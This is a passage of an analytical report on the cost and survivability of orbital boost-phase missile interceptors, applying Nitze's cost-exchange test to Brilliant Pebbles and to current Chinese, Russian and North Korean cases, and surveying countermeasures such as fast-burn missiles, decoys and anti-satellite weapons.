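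Nobody has shown that such an interceptor is practical. Stein and colleagues found little public evidence that anyone could build one at a reasonable weight, and the American Physical Society's 2003 study described speeds much above 5 km per second as highly aspirational. A moderate increase in speed seems more realistic and could roughly halve the constellation's cost if the larger boosters were cheap.

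### Replacing a fifth of the satellites every year

Even with cheap launch, operators would have to replace satellites lost to drag and failed parts. Stein and colleagues put these losses at about a fifth of the constellation each year. In 2004, Arthur and Samanta Roy more optimistically assumed that satellites would last seven years.

A fifth of the Hami constellation at 4 km per second is about 5,460 satellites a year. With launch at $100 per kilogram, these would cost about $7.5 billion a year at the low hardware price and $121 billion at the high one. Over 20 years, the defender would need four complete sets, costing about $150 billion or $2.4 trillion.

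Starship could make this volume much easier to launch, whatever its price. By weight alone, a Falcon 9 can carry 24 of the 715 kg satellites, and a Starship lifting 100 tonnes could carry 139. Replacing a fifth of the Hami constellation each year would take about 230 Falcon 9 launches or about 40 Starship launches. The defender might need more Starship flights than that, because a rocket releases its whole load into one orbit and the interceptors have to occupy many. ExecutiveGov's *Study Says Cost of Building Missile Interceptors in Orbit 40% Lower* reports that the Budget Office thought this need to spread out the satellites favored smaller rockets.

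Higher orbits would reduce drag. Arthur and Samanta Roy chose altitudes of 250 to 300 km because satellites in higher orbits cost more to launch and are farther from their targets. Cheap launch makes the added cost matter less, but it doesn't shorten the distance.

Against a missile launched from Hami, a 4 km per second interceptor can travel about 640 km before the missile's engines stop. From an altitude of 300 km, it has to descend about 100 km to meet the missile. From 600 km, it would have to descend about 400 km, leaving less of its range for sideways travel. The satellites would also have to cover a larger sphere. With both effects included, the averaging formula gives a constellation about 70 percent larger at 600 km than at 300 km. To avoid buying more satellites per year, each would have to last about eight and a half years instead of five.

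Interceptors in the higher orbit could not hit the fast-burn missiles in the North Korean case. The interceptors can travel only 280 km in the time available, which is not enough to descend to the missiles.

Refueling satellites in low orbits would let them counteract drag for longer. Stein and colleagues doubt that this would work well for thousands of interceptors. Each would need a refueling port, and the defender would have to buy a fleet of tankers and carry out thousands of close approaches, each with some risk of an accident. Electronics and other parts would still wear out. Refueling makes more sense for a few expensive satellites in high orbits than for many interchangeable ones. If launch became nearly free and an interceptor satellite cost only $1.4 million in orbit, replacing it might well be cheaper than sending a tanker.

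### How far the Starlink comparison goes

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet network, is the best evidence that a company can build and maintain a constellation of this size. It has more than 10,000 satellites, compared with 7,800 in the Budget Office's design. Its satellites last about five years on average, so keeping 10,000 in orbit requires about 2,000 replacements a year, more than the Budget Office's design would need. The Hami constellation is no longer an absurd proposal, though it would be almost three times the size of Starlink.

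Unlike a Starlink satellite, an interceptor has a rocket booster and a fueled kill vehicle, which together account for 510 kg of the 715 kg design. The other 205 kg is the life jacket, the part that most resembles a communications satellite. The 1991 estimate for Brilliant Pebbles included $0.9 billion for life jackets and $1.6 billion for the interceptors inside them. On those proportions, even if Starlink's methods made life jackets free, almost two-thirds of the hardware cost would remain.

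SpaceX also uses its satellites all the time, so it can find faults and correct them in the next batch. An interceptor might wait in orbit for five years and then have to ignite its motor, find a missile and hit it within two or three minutes. Its operators could check the electronics while it waited, but firing the motor would use up the interceptor. They would have to use up interceptors regularly in tests to learn how well motors and thrusters work after years in orbit. Starlink's subscribers help pay for its replacements, while the government would have to pay for every interceptor.

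## Can a rival add missiles more cheaply than the defender adds interceptors?

A rival could respond to a constellation of interceptors by building more missiles, and the defender would then have to put more interceptors in orbit or let the extra missiles through. The cost-exchange ratio is how much the defender must spend to offset each additional dollar the attacker spends. If a new missile costs $50 million and the interceptors needed to stop it cost $100 million, the ratio is 2. The attacker spends more than the defender only if the ratio is below 1.

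### Nitze's test

Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, made it a condition for building missile defenses that adding interceptors cost less than adding missiles. In a Philadelphia speech on February 20, 1985, he described a plan to cut nuclear arsenals sharply while relying more on defenses. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the speech says that a week later a senior US official recorded the Soviets' argument that the Strategic Defense Initiative would instead force them to enlarge their ICBM force.

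Nitze said that a new defense had to work, survive attack and be "cost effective at the margin". By the last condition he meant that expanding the defense had to be cheap enough to leave the other side no incentive to add missiles (Costlow 2022, *A Curious Criterion*). Otherwise the defense would encourage the buildup it was supposed to end. Nitze later wrote that US technology could not meet this condition at the time, though he thought a breakthrough was possible. Some critics suspected that he really wanted to trade the program away for Soviet concessions.

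The relevant comparison is between the cost of one more missile and the cost of stopping it, because money already spent does not affect what either side should do next. Suppose a defender has spent $500 billion on a system that can stop 100 missiles. If another missile costs $40 million and stopping it would cost $20 million, the rival gains little by building it, no matter how expensive the system was. If stopping it would cost $1 billion, the rival can overcome the defense for a tiny fraction of the defense's price. Marginal cost therefore determines whether the system will keep working after the rival responds, although total cost still determines whether a country can afford it.

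*Star Wars* (Donohue 1994), an account of a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, shows how much the cost comparison depends on how missile costs are counted. The RAND team included 15 years of upkeep for Soviet missiles because the defender's satellites were meant to last that long. It left out what the Soviet Union had already spent on its missiles. Many supporters of the program priced Soviet missiles by comparison with the MX, the newest US ICBM. The RAND team refused to do this because the United States had built only 100 MXs, so each carried a large share of the development cost.

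The team found ratios of 1.5 to 5.8 for two early designs, with the higher values for defenses that had to protect 90 percent of the targets under attack. The team assumed that sensors could tell warheads from light decoys. Donohue concluded that only very light interceptors might bring the ratio below 1. *Cost of space-based laser ballistic missile defense*, a paper in *Science*, found a ratio well above 1 for orbiting lasers, even assuming low prices for the defense and high prices for the missiles.

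### The 600 seconds

Brilliant Pebbles was a plan for the kind of light interceptors that the RAND team had recommended. In *Survivability and Effectiveness of Near-Term Strategic Defense* (January 1990), Canavan and Teller compared the costs of attack and defense and found light, self-reliant interceptors the most effective. They made their case in *Nature* that April. According to Stein and colleagues, Canavan and Teller argued that pebbles would pass Nitze's test and proposed a trial constellation of 100 for $1 billion. They allowed about 600 seconds to intercept an SS-18.

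In *Average Deployments Versus Missile and Defender Parameters*, Canavan divided the 600 seconds into about 300 seconds of burning and 300 seconds of releasing warheads.

The physicist Richard Garwin replied in Nature later that year. He accepted Canavan's figure of 40 kg for an interceptor but objected to the time allowed. The Soviet Union already had a solid-fuel missile, the Topol, which Garwin estimated would burn for 180 seconds. Russian data later gave a burn time of 186 seconds for a space rocket based on the Topol. Garwin argued that the Soviets could also build a single-warhead missile that burned for only 100 seconds and weighed 5 percent more than a slower one.

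Stein and colleagues later calculated that the SS-18 burns for 245 to 264 seconds, using published data on Dnepr, a space rocket that Russia built from the missile. Canavan's burn time of 300 seconds was therefore somewhat too long, but most of the error came from treating the time spent releasing warheads as equally useful.

The effect on the test also depends on the missile's price. Canavan assumed $200 million for a heavy missile and $1 million for an interceptor. *Dome of Delusion* (Moric 2025) estimates that a Russian or Chinese ICBM costs $42 million today, which is about $17 million in 1990 dollars. The table applies the averaging formula to the silo field at Dombarovsky, with 6 km per second interceptors that cost $1 million each and a 30-second release time.

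| Latest useful intercept, seconds after launch | Interceptors per added missile | Ratio if the missile costs $200 million | Ratio if the missile costs $17 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 (Canavan and Teller) | 11 | 0.06 | 0.7 |
| 345 (SS-18 burn plus 100 seconds) | 36 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 245 (SS-18 burn) | 74 | 0.4 | 4 |
| 100 (Garwin's fast-burn missile) | 601 | 3 | 35 |

Cutting the time from 600 to 245 seconds raises the number of interceptors needed almost sevenfold. If the missile costs $17 million, that change alone takes the defense from passing to clearly failing. If it costs $200 million, the defense still passes against the SS-18 and fails only against Garwin's faster missile. The SS-18 carried ten warheads, twice as many as Moric's missile, so its real price was probably between the two. The claim that pebbles would pass therefore rested on generous assumptions about both time and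 price.

The time available to intercept the missiles matters less if they are far apart. For 1,000 Soviet missiles spread over an area 1,800 km in radius, Canavan calculated that about 5,000 interceptors could engage them all within 600 seconds. Hitting every missile before it began to release warheads would take about 12,000 interceptors, or 2.4 times as many.

Canavan's own results also worsened as the attack became harder to stop. The first interceptors would destroy $24 worth of missiles for every dollar they cost. Against much faster missiles launched from compact areas, the return fell to about $2. Returns fell as the constellation grew, too. At 15,000 interceptors, each additional dollar would destroy only 40 cents' worth of missiles. Canavan recommended stopping before that point to avoid encouraging the Soviets to build more missiles.

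Canavan (1990), in *SDI*, had already accepted that faster missiles in smaller areas could make the interceptors ten times less effective, and he proposed making them ten times cheaper to compensate. He also thought it unfair to judge today's interceptors against tomorrow's missiles, since interceptors would improve too. That was reasonable, but estimates of the pebbles' price were rising at the time. *Near-term boost-phase defense sensitivities*, also from Los Alamos National Laboratory, found that the defense had an adequate margin at expected prices, but that weaker interceptors or more expensive sensors would eliminate it.

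### One more missile at Hami

The same calculation for a current threat gives a much worse result for the defender. If China added one missile to the 110 at Hami and could launch all 111 together, the defender would need about 248 more satellites, because the absentee ratio there is 248. At the low price Stein and colleagues use, $4.3 million per satellite including launch, those satellites would cost about $1.1 billion.

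The four sets needed over 20 years would cost about $4.3 billion. Buying the first set and then replacing a fifth of it every year for 20 years would cost $5.3 billion.

Moric based the $42 million estimate for a Russian or Chinese missile on historical prices, adjusted for inflation and purchasing power. The estimate includes maintenance and a silo. The next table compares the missile's cost with that of 248 interceptors at three prices. The lowest price combines cheap hardware with Starship's hoped-for launch price, and the highest is the Congressional Budget Office's average.

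| Price of each satellite in orbit | First set | Four sets over 20 years | Defender's 20-year cost per attacker's dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.4 million | $350 million | $1.4 billion | $33 |
| $4.3 million | $1.1 billion | $4.3 billion | $102 |
| $22 million | $5.5 billion | $22 billion | $520 |

The break-even price is the most that a satellite could cost, including launch, for the defender to spend no more than the attacker:

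break-even price = cost of one added missile / (absentee ratio × sets of satellites)

For Hami over 20 years, the target is $42 million / (248 × 4), or about $42,000 per satellite. Counting only the first set of satellites, it is about $169,000. Launching a 715 kg satellite at $100 per kilogram would cost $71,500, which exceeds the 20-year target even without the cost of the hardware.

US missiles have cost far more, but they are an uncertain guide to Chinese prices. Donohue warned about the MX that a short production run makes each missile look very expensive. Canavan's figure of $200 million for a heavy missile is about $490 million in today's dollars, nearly 12 times Moric's estimate. Even if a missile at Hami cost that much, the 20-year break-even price would be about $490,000 per satellite, roughly a third of the lowest price in the table.

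The Sarmat is a better case for the defender. If interceptors can strike up to 100 seconds after the missile's engines stop, the defender needs only 78 more satellites for each added Sarmat. At $4.3 million each, those satellites would cost about $335 million. If a Sarmat cost $490 million, the defense would pass Nitze's test counting only the first set of satellites, but it would fail over 20 years because the cost would reach $1.3 billion. Even then, many of the Sarmat's warheads would get through.

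China could also buy faster-burning missiles instead of adding more. If it replaced all 110 missiles at Hami with ones that burned for 100 seconds, the defender would need about 103,000 more satellites, which would cost about $440 billion, not counting replacement satellites. At Moric's price, the 110 new missiles would cost $4.6 billion, or less if China reused the silos.

The Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* (1985) argued that responding with fast-burn missiles would be ruinous for the Soviet Union. Moscow would have to rebuild most of its ICBM force, and it would need more missiles because fast-burn missiles carry less. The new missiles would arrive at least ten years after Moscow learned which defense the United States had chosen. The price of the electronics that defenses depend on was also falling quickly.

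The delay would help the defender, at least for a while. But the cost argument fails at today's estimates, since the defender would spend almost $100 for each dollar China spent on new missiles. The loss of payload may also be modest. Stein and colleagues cite a report to an early review of the Strategic Defense Initiative, which found that a solid-fuel missile could burn out in 60 seconds while giving up less than 20 percent of its payload. A country that was already replacing old missiles would pay only the extra cost of making the new ones burn faster.

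### Where the new missile stands

The figure of 248 satellites per missile assumes that China adds missiles where they are hardest to counter. Missiles at a base more than 1,330 km from its existing fields might require no new interceptors, so their cost-exchange ratio would be zero until the base held too many for the existing constellation to handle. About 41,000 interceptors could engage missiles from all 320 of China's desert silos, an average of 128 per missile rather than 248.

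This makes a single ratio less useful, but it helps the defender only if the attacker chooses poor locations for its new missiles. China could add missiles at Hami or Yumen. The ratio for the first set of satellites would fall to 1 only if China spread its new missiles equally among about 25 launch areas, each at least 1,330 km from the next. China does not have room for that many, because the area from which interceptors can reach Hami is about a seventh the size of the country.

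A rival that feared a counterforce strike might still spread its missiles out, even though this would make them somewhat less efficient against the interceptors. It could also keep them together and spend more on protecting them.

### Missiles without warheads

An attacker could worsen the ratio further by adding missiles that carry no warhead. Soviet scientists proposed this in 1986 as one response to the Strategic Defense Initiative, and Stein and colleagues include cheap, unarmed ICBMs with rudimentary guidance among the options open to Russia and China today. A defender cannot tell during the boost phase whether a missile is armed, so it needs as many interceptors for each decoy as for a real missile. If a decoy cost half as much as a real missile, the break-even price at Hami would fall to about $21,000 per satellite.

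A decoy has to resemble an ICBM only until the defender fires. A rocket with little more than a first stage might fool a defender who fires after 30 or 45 seconds, before a solid-fuel missile has finished burning its first stage. Waiting until 75 seconds would expose the simplest decoys but, as the Hami case showed, would nearly double the size of the constellation needed. Decoys also need launchers, and a decoy in a silo takes the place of a real missile.

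In the 1960s, opponents of missile defense could point out that the Soviet Union could add warheads more cheaply than the United States could add interceptors. Boost-phase interceptors strike before the warheads separate, so an attacker has to add whole missiles, which cost more, rather than put more warheads on existing ones. This is the best economic argument for boost-phase interception, but the absentee ratio at Hami outweighs it many times over.

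The attacker also has costs that Moric does not list, including warheads and crews. For the defender to break even on the first set of satellites at $4.3 million each, these would have to raise China's total cost for a missile at Hami to about $1.1 billion, 25 times Moric's estimate. The RAND team put the yearly operating cost of a US Minuteman missile at $135,000 in the mid-1980s, or about $2 million over 15 years. Tripling that to allow for inflation would add only about $6 million per missile.

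### When a defender can pay anyway

Costlow, a former Pentagon official who favors missile defense, thinks that failing Nitze's test should never have been enough to rule out a defense that works. He notes that the United States buys $13 billion aircraft carriers even though a much cheaper weapon might sink one. If interceptors stopped ten North Korean warheads headed for US cities, he argues, nobody would complain that they had cost more than the missiles. He also points out that the test depends on several assumptions, including that the rival knows the true cost ratio, has money to spare, and wants to spend it on missiles instead of something more pressing.

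Spending $4.3 billion over 20 years would be a small price for saving a city, but it buys that protection only until the rival builds another missile. A defender that only wants to limit damage may be able to tolerate falling somewhat behind, but if the shield is meant to end deterrence, a rival could restore the threat by getting a few more missiles through.

Russia and China would have strong reasons to find the money, since their ability to resist US demands would be at stake. According to Zhang, US missile defenses helped prompt China's recent buildup, and those defenses include only a few dozen ground-based interceptors to protect US territory from ICBMs.

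A defender can afford an unfavorable cost ratio if it is richer than its rival by a larger factor. The U.S. economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, so if both countries spent the same share of their economies on the race, the United States could keep up at a ratio of up to about 15. Its advantage over China is much smaller, and the ratio at Hami is about 25 for the first set of satellites and about 100 over 20 years. If China spent $1 billion a year on new missiles for Hami, it could add about 24 annually. The defender would have to spend about $25 billion on new interceptors to counter each year's missiles, and $75 billion more to replace those interceptors over the following two decades.

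North Korea has far less money to spend, so the United States could afford a much worse cost ratio against it than against Russia or China. Moric estimated that a defender using ground- and sea-based interceptors against Russia or China would spend 8 times as much as the attacker in an ideal case and 70 times as much in a more realistic one. He thought the United States might be able to bear that against North Korea but not against the two larger powers. Orbital interceptors would be harder to justify if North Korea acquired fast-burn missiles. Each such missile added to the base disguised as a golf course would require about 1,400 more satellites, and the first set would cost about $6 billion.

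## How could a rival defeat the interceptors?

A rival's simplest answer to an orbital defense is to build more missiles. It could also build missiles that are harder to intercept, time its launches to exhaust the interceptors, or attack the constellation. Soviet scientists published a list of such methods in 1986 as part of an "asymmetric response" to the Strategic Defense Initiative. Stein and colleagues think Russia and China could easily adopt the most effective ones.

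Decoys help the attacker less in the boost phase than in midcourse, because a decoy for a burning ICBM has to give off as much heat as a real one. In *Airborne Boost-Phase Ballistic Missile Defense*, Wilkening (2004) judged countermeasures harder to devise against boost-phase defenses than midcourse ones. Dimming a missile's exhaust would probably not work, because US early-warning satellites could already track aircraft flying on afterburner in the 1980s, and their successors are probably more sensitive.

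### Missiles that burn out sooner

A fast-burn missile shortens the intercept window, so the defender needs many more interceptors. Some published estimates are lower than Garwin's 100 seconds. The 60-second figure that Stein and colleagues cite came from a report to the Fletcher panel, which reviewed missile defense technology for the Reagan administration in 1983. *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space* (Carter 1984), a background paper for Congress, described Pentagon studies that found a missile about the size of the MX could burn out in less than a minute if it carried 25 percent less payload.

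In *Space-based Ballistic Missile Defense*, Bethe, Garwin and colleagues (1984) used Carter's figures to compare ordinary and fast-burn versions of two US missiles. One was the Midgetman, a small single-warhead missile then in early planning.

| Missile | Weight | Burn time | Altitude when the engines stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| MX | 89 tonnes | 180 seconds | 200 km |
| MX, fast-burn version | 87 tonnes | 50 seconds | 90 km |
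| Midgetman | 19 tonnes | 220 seconds | 340 km |
| Midgetman, fast-burn version | 22 tonnes | 50 seconds | 80 km |

The low burnout altitude also makes the missile harder to reach. Suppose a missile burns out after 60 seconds at 90 km, and the defender fires just 15 seconds after launch. An interceptor that accelerates at 15 times the force of gravity, as Wright assumes, can cover at most about 150 km in the remaining 45 seconds. From an orbit at 300 km, it would have to descend 210 km. No interceptor in that orbit could hit the missile before its engines stopped, however many the defender deployed.

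The attacker gives up some payload and some flexibility. According to *Booster Characteristics*, a chapter of Carter's paper, the air at 90 km is too dense to release light decoys or aim warheads very precisely. A missile that needs to do either must spend another 10 to 15 seconds maneuvering up to 110 km. Carter estimated that small single-warhead missiles, including fast-burn ones, would cost $10–15 million each if the United States bought 1,000. That is roughly $30–50 million today, close to Moric's estimate for a Russian or Chinese ICBM. Carter's figure was two to three times the MX's cost per warhead, but much of the difference came from putting only one warhead on each missile.

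The fast-burn versions in the table were never built, but Russian engineers reportedly designed the Topol-M to burn much faster than the older Topol. Existing missiles can also burn for slightly less time without modification. Lamb points out in *The "Golden Dome"* that a missile launched from the nearest Russian base could reach Seattle after burning for only 150 seconds instead of the usual 170. As with the defense of Alaska, losing those 20 seconds could nearly double the number of interceptors needed.

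Even interceptors fired 15 seconds after a missile's launch would be too late to stop it if it burns for only 60 seconds. The defender would have to let such missiles through the orbital layer and try to stop their warheads in midcourse or later. The missiles' smaller payloads would make that somewhat easier.

### A separate final stage for each warhead

A rival could give each warhead its own small post-boost vehicle, so that all the warheads can separate at once. An interceptor that arrives soon after the engines stop then destroys only one. An ordinary post-boost vehicle can take minutes to release all its warheads, so the same interceptor may still destroy most of them with one hit.

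Russia tested this arrangement on September 12, 2017, according to The Diplomat (2017). A Russian defense official told the state news agency TASS that the test involved an experimental "detachable" warhead. Some analysts believe China's new DF-61 missile also uses separate vehicles, but they base this mainly on how China names its missiles. The drawback for the attacker is that several small vehicles weigh more than one large one, so a missile might carry three warheads instead of four.

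Separate vehicles would mainly help slow-burning missiles with many warheads. In the Sarmat case, the defender could no longer count on the 100 seconds after the engines stopped, and would need about 5,500 interceptors instead of about 2,600. But a hit before burnout would still make all the warheads fall short of their targets.

### Exhausting the interceptors

A rival could overwhelm the interceptors by launching many missiles at once, which requires no new technology. In the Congressional Budget Office's example, the defender keeps 20 interceptors within reach of the launch site. If China simultaneously launched all 110 missiles based at Hami and each interceptor hit a different one, 90 would still get through. The attacker has to coordinate the launches and accept the risk of keeping its missiles fairly close together.

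The defender can respond with more interceptors in orbit or with other layers of defense. *Missile Defense for the 21st Century* (Peters 2026, Heritage Foundation) proposes a layered defense that could stop at least 100 missiles, including 1,500 to 2,200 interceptors in orbit. By the averaging formula, only about nine of 2,200 interceptors that fly at 4 km per second would be within reach of Hami during the boost phase. The ground-based layers would have to stop nearly all the remaining missiles.

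Cheap dummy launches would enlarge a salvo, and a country could also use them in peacetime. Stein and colleagues imagine China regularly launching research rockets whose exhaust resembles that of a DF-31's first stage, so that the United States wastes interceptors on them. The direct losses would be small. If China launched one rocket a week and the United States fired two interceptors at each, the United States would lose 104 satellites a year, about 2 percent of the number it would already be replacing in the Hami constellation.

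The greater danger is that after shooting at several harmless rockets, US commanders might wait for more tracking data before firing again. The longer release time would let more real missiles through. Commanders could reserve the short release time for large salvos, which are less likely to be harmless, but a single real missile might then escape.

An attacker could also send a second wave through the gap left by the first. Interceptors that have fired leave a gap in the constellation that moves along with the surrounding satellites. Mobile missiles based 1,000 km farther along the satellites' path would have the gap overhead a little more than two minutes later. The tactic uses existing weapons but requires good timing and launchers in the right place. Stein and colleagues note that the defender can spread its satellites over many crossing orbits, so that other interceptors move into the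 gap and coverage there is thinned rather than lost.

A missile can also fly a depressed trajectory, which is flatter and lower than usual. This reduces its range or payload and exposes it to more heat and strain, but interceptors must descend farther to reach it. If a missile at Hami burned out at 100 km instead of 200 km, the number of interceptors needed would rise by only about 8 percent under the averaging formula. For missiles at the North Korean base that burn for 100 seconds, the same change would raise the number by more than 75 percent, because the interceptors have so little range to spare. Depressed trajectories are therefore most useful when combined with a short burn.

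### Shooting down the satellites

A rocket needs much less fuel to reach a satellite's altitude than to put a satellite into orbit there. *ASATs vs. Brilliant Pebbles* (Speed, 1990) calculated that reaching a 500 km orbit takes a total velocity of about 9.7 km per second, including losses to gravity and air resistance, while climbing straight up to the same height takes about 3.5 km per second. An anti-satellite rocket making that climb would weigh only about seven times as much as its payload. The payload could also be lighter than its target, since the US Air Force had already built a 15 kg anti-satellite homing vehicle.

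Speed, who worked at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, estimated that a pebble in orbit would cost $2 million and an anti-satellite weapon $500,000. The attacker would not have to destroy the whole constellation. It could open a gap just before launching its missiles by destroying only the interceptors within reach of them. The ratio of the two sides' costs is then

cost ratio = price of one interceptor satellite / (share of interceptors within reach × price of one anti-satellite weapon)

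With a tenth of the pebbles within reach, the cost ratio is $2 million / (0.1 × $500,000), or 40 to 1 in the attacker's favor. That tenth includes pebbles that could reach a missile only after burnout. If the defender had to intercept during the boost phase, just 1 or 2 percent would be within reach, and the ratio would rise to between 200 and 400 to 1. These figures assume that every anti-satellite weapon hits and that the pebbles have no defenses.

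Speed also considered a war of attrition, in which the Soviet Union shot down pebbles over months and the United States kept replacing them. The Soviet Union would then gain nothing from the absentee ratio, because it would be destroying satellites one for one, and its advantage would fall to 4 to 1.

Both sides' prices have changed since 1990. The table applies Speed's method to the Hami constellation, where one interceptor in 248 is within reach. It assumes an anti-satellite weapon costs $30 million, about the price of the Navy's SM-3 Block IIA interceptor. A ratio above 1 favors the attacker.

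| Price of each satellite in orbit | Opening a gap before an attack | War of attrition |
|---|---|---|
| $4.3 million | 36 | 0.14 |
| $22 million | 182 | 0.73 |

Even if anti-satellite weapons are expensive, an attacker can open a gap in the defense for far less than the defender would have to spend on extra satellites to prevent it. But a war of attrition could favor the defender, contrary to Speed's finding, unless Russia or China can build these weapons for much less than $30 million each. They may well be able to, since Speed's estimate is equivalent to only about $1.2 million per weapon today.

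China and Russia have both tested ground-launched weapons that destroy satellites by collision. Destroying one satellite in a test is far easier than destroying, within a few minutes, the 110 interceptors in reach of Hami and others about to arrive. A rival would need to build hundreds of weapons and coordinate them precisely. North Korea announced in February 2026 that it would develop "special assets" for attacking satellites. Stein and colleagues suspect these might include a nuclear-armed missile, which would not need to hit its target directly.

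### Lasers, space mines and nuclear explosions

How well other attacks would work depends heavily on the number of satellites. Garwin argued that nothing could protect a low-orbit satellite costing hundreds of millions of dollars from a determined adversary, but that a large group of identical-looking satellites, most of them decoys, could survive. In Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Notes on Space, Satellites, and Survivability* (1991), Canavan used the same reasoning to argue against putting ten pebbles on one carrier to save money, because the carrier would be ten times as valuable a target and so about a tenth as likely to survive.

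Stein and colleagues think Russia or China could dazzle interceptors, or the satellites that detect launches, by flooding their sensors with laser light. Both countries already have lasers for dazzling satellites. Russia's Peresvet is a truck-mounted laser that protects mobile ICBMs from reconnaissance satellites. Sergei Shoigu, then the defense minister, said in 2019 that it was in service with at least five missile divisions. China has fixed dazzling sites and probably a mobile laser.

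A ground-based laser can attack only one satellite at a time, and a satellite in low orbit stays in view for only about 100 seconds. Canavan therefore thought lasers could not clear a path for a sudden attack but would be dangerous in a long campaign. Generating more laser power on the ground costs less than launching heavier shielding, and correcting for atmospheric blurring could make a laser about 100 times more effective. For now, dazzling threatens a few reconnaissance satellites more than it threatens thousands of interceptors, most of which are outside the laser's line of sight. But the interceptors would be dazzled over the launch site, where their sensors need a clear view.

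Russia and China have also invested in co-orbital weapons, which maneuver close to a satellite. A space mine, which is a co-orbital weapon with an explosive charge, could follow its target for months and explode on command. Stein and colleagues found less evidence that China has built space mines. Mines suit attacks on a few valuable satellites, because the attacker has to launch a separate mine into a matching orbit for each one. Canavan noted that an interceptor could also move slightly and release decoys, so the mine would have to tell the interceptor from the decoys with its own small sensors.

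A nuclear explosion in orbit could affect many satellites at once. Canavan estimated that a nuclear anti-satellite weapon could kill satellites 10 to 100 km away. But the interceptors in the Hami constellation would be about 110 km apart on average, so an explosion with that range would destroy no more than two or three of them.

The weapon's other effects reach much farther. Stein and colleagues write that its electromagnetic pulse could damage satellites in the explosion's line of sight, and that the radiation it added to the belts around the Earth would damage others later. If the explosion and the interceptors were both at 300 km, up to one in eight of the Hami interceptors could be in the line of sight, possibly including all those within reach of the launch site. How many failed would depend on their shielding. The radiation would also threaten the attacker's own satellites.

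US officials have said that Russia has an active program to put a nuclear weapon in low orbit, which the Outer Space Treaty forbids. Such a weapon may be the most serious threat to a dispersed constellation because it could disable many satellites at once.

### Protecting the constellation

Canavan disagreed with Speed about whether the defender could win. In his Los Alamos National Laboratory paper, he estimated that shielding, maneuvering and decoys would force an attacker to spend 2 to 10 times as much as the defender, and several times more than that against single pebbles. He reasoned that a satellite able to evade a nuclear weapon could surely evade a weapon that had to come within a meter. He wrote that pilots in Southeast Asia had survived many missile attacks by turning sharply and dropping flares once they knew a missile was coming.

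Critics in a 1988 American Physical Society newsletter doubted that a large satellite could outmaneuver a heat-seeking weapon a hundredth of its weight. Brilliant Pebbles interceptors would have been lighter than the satellites these critics had in mind, but today's 715 kg design would again be much heavier than a small homing vehicle.

Decoys are more promising. If a satellite under attack released 30 convincing decoys, a single weapon would have about a 3 percent chance of targeting the real satellite. Speed thought that in a war of attrition the attacker could fire a cheap dummy rocket, wait for the light decoys to drift away from the satellite, and then shoot again. An attacker trying to open a gap for its missiles would not have time to wait, unless false attacks had already made the satellites use up their decoys.

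Cheap launch strengthens the case for decoys. In one of Speed's examples, half the interceptors within reach would survive if each had 185 one-kilogram decoys. Launching those decoys for 10,000 satellites would cost over $27 billion at 1990 prices, but about $8 billion at Falcon 9's current list price. For the $4.3 million satellites at Hami, the two sides' costs would be equal with about 36 decoys per satellite, or almost a million decoys in orbit. This assumes that an anti-satellite weapon costs $30 million, the decoys cost nothing to make, and the attacker has to shoot at every one. If the attacker's weapons cost $1.2 million each, decoys would hardly be worth launching.

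Interceptors could also shoot back. Speed saw little promise in small defensive rockets, because the incoming weapon would be cold and hard to see, and the rockets would cost about as much as the pebbles. If the weapon and the defensive rocket each worked 90 percent of the time, a satellite would have a 39 percent chance of surviving ten shots and a 6 percent chance of surviving 30. In *Defending the Defenders*, Canavan (1991) considered using pebbles to defend the constellation against particle-beam weapons launched from the ground at the last moment.

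Peters expects commercial rockets to replace lost interceptors quickly, which would help in a war of attrition, particularly if Starship can carry more than 100 satellites at a time. But missiles could pass through a gap that lasts only a few minutes, and no rocket could refill it that fast. Satellites with spare fuel could spread out to close the gap, though that would also take time and thin the coverage elsewhere.

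No one has tested how any of these contests would turn out. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technology, concluded in its study of the Strategic Defense Initiative that the satellites' survival would depend heavily on a continuing competition between weapons and countermeasures.

The defender's best protection may be that an attack on the constellation gives warning. A country planning a surprise nuclear strike would have to destroy many satellites just before launching its missiles. The United States would have time to put its forces on alert, and might conclude that nuclear war had begun. Even shooting down satellites slowly in peacetime could lead to war. Speed called it a very serious move, but he doubted that the United States would have a good response. A threat of nuclear attack would not be credible unless the shield were nearly perfect, and destroying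 Soviet satellites in return would start an exchange in which the United States had more to lose because it depended more on space.

### What a rival could use after being attacked

The danger of starting a war would not restrain a country that had already suffered a nuclear attack. Deterrence depends more on which countermeasures would still work after the first strike.

Salvos, second waves and dummy launches require no new types of weapon, but they depend on coordination. A country that had lost most of its silos and some of its communications might have to launch its remaining missiles a few at a time, which would make them much easier to intercept. Fixed laser sites and anti-satellite launchers would also be targets in the first strike. Mobile systems such as Peresvet would have a better chance of surviving.

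Fast-burn engines and separate post-boost vehicles would help every missile that survives, so they would not depend on coordination, but they would take the longest to introduce. The American Physical Society's panel estimates that developing and deploying a major weapon system takes a decade or more. A country could shorten the wait by putting faster engines into missiles it already planned to replace. It would also have warning, because the United States would need years to launch thousands of interceptors and could not hide them.

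## Which nuclear weapons would boost-phase interceptors not stop?

A boost-phase interceptor can hit only a weapon that climbs toward space on a large rocket. Most long-range nuclear warheads are carried by such rockets, which are launched from silos, trucks or submarines. The interceptors cannot reach bombers, cruise missiles or torpedoes, however many satellites the defender buys. The table breaks down the three largest arsenals by delivery system.

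| Warheads on | Russia | United States | China | Could boost-phase interceptors hit them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 892 | 400 | 409 | Yes |
| Submarine-launched ballistic missiles | 704 | 970 | 72 | Yes, if the orbits cover the launch point |
| Bombers | 200 | 300 | 20 | No, except perhaps China's |
| Shorter-range weapons | 0 | 100 | 100 | US bombs no, Chinese missiles perhaps |
| Total | 1,796 | 1,770 | 601 | |

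The Russian estimates are for March 2026 and come from *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026). The US total comes from *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026). The US breakdown comes from their 2024 count, which reached the same total. The Russian and US columns count only deployed warheads. China stores nearly all its warheads, so its column counts every warhead that Kristensen and colleagues assign to a launcher. The US column shows the warheads that another country's shield would face.

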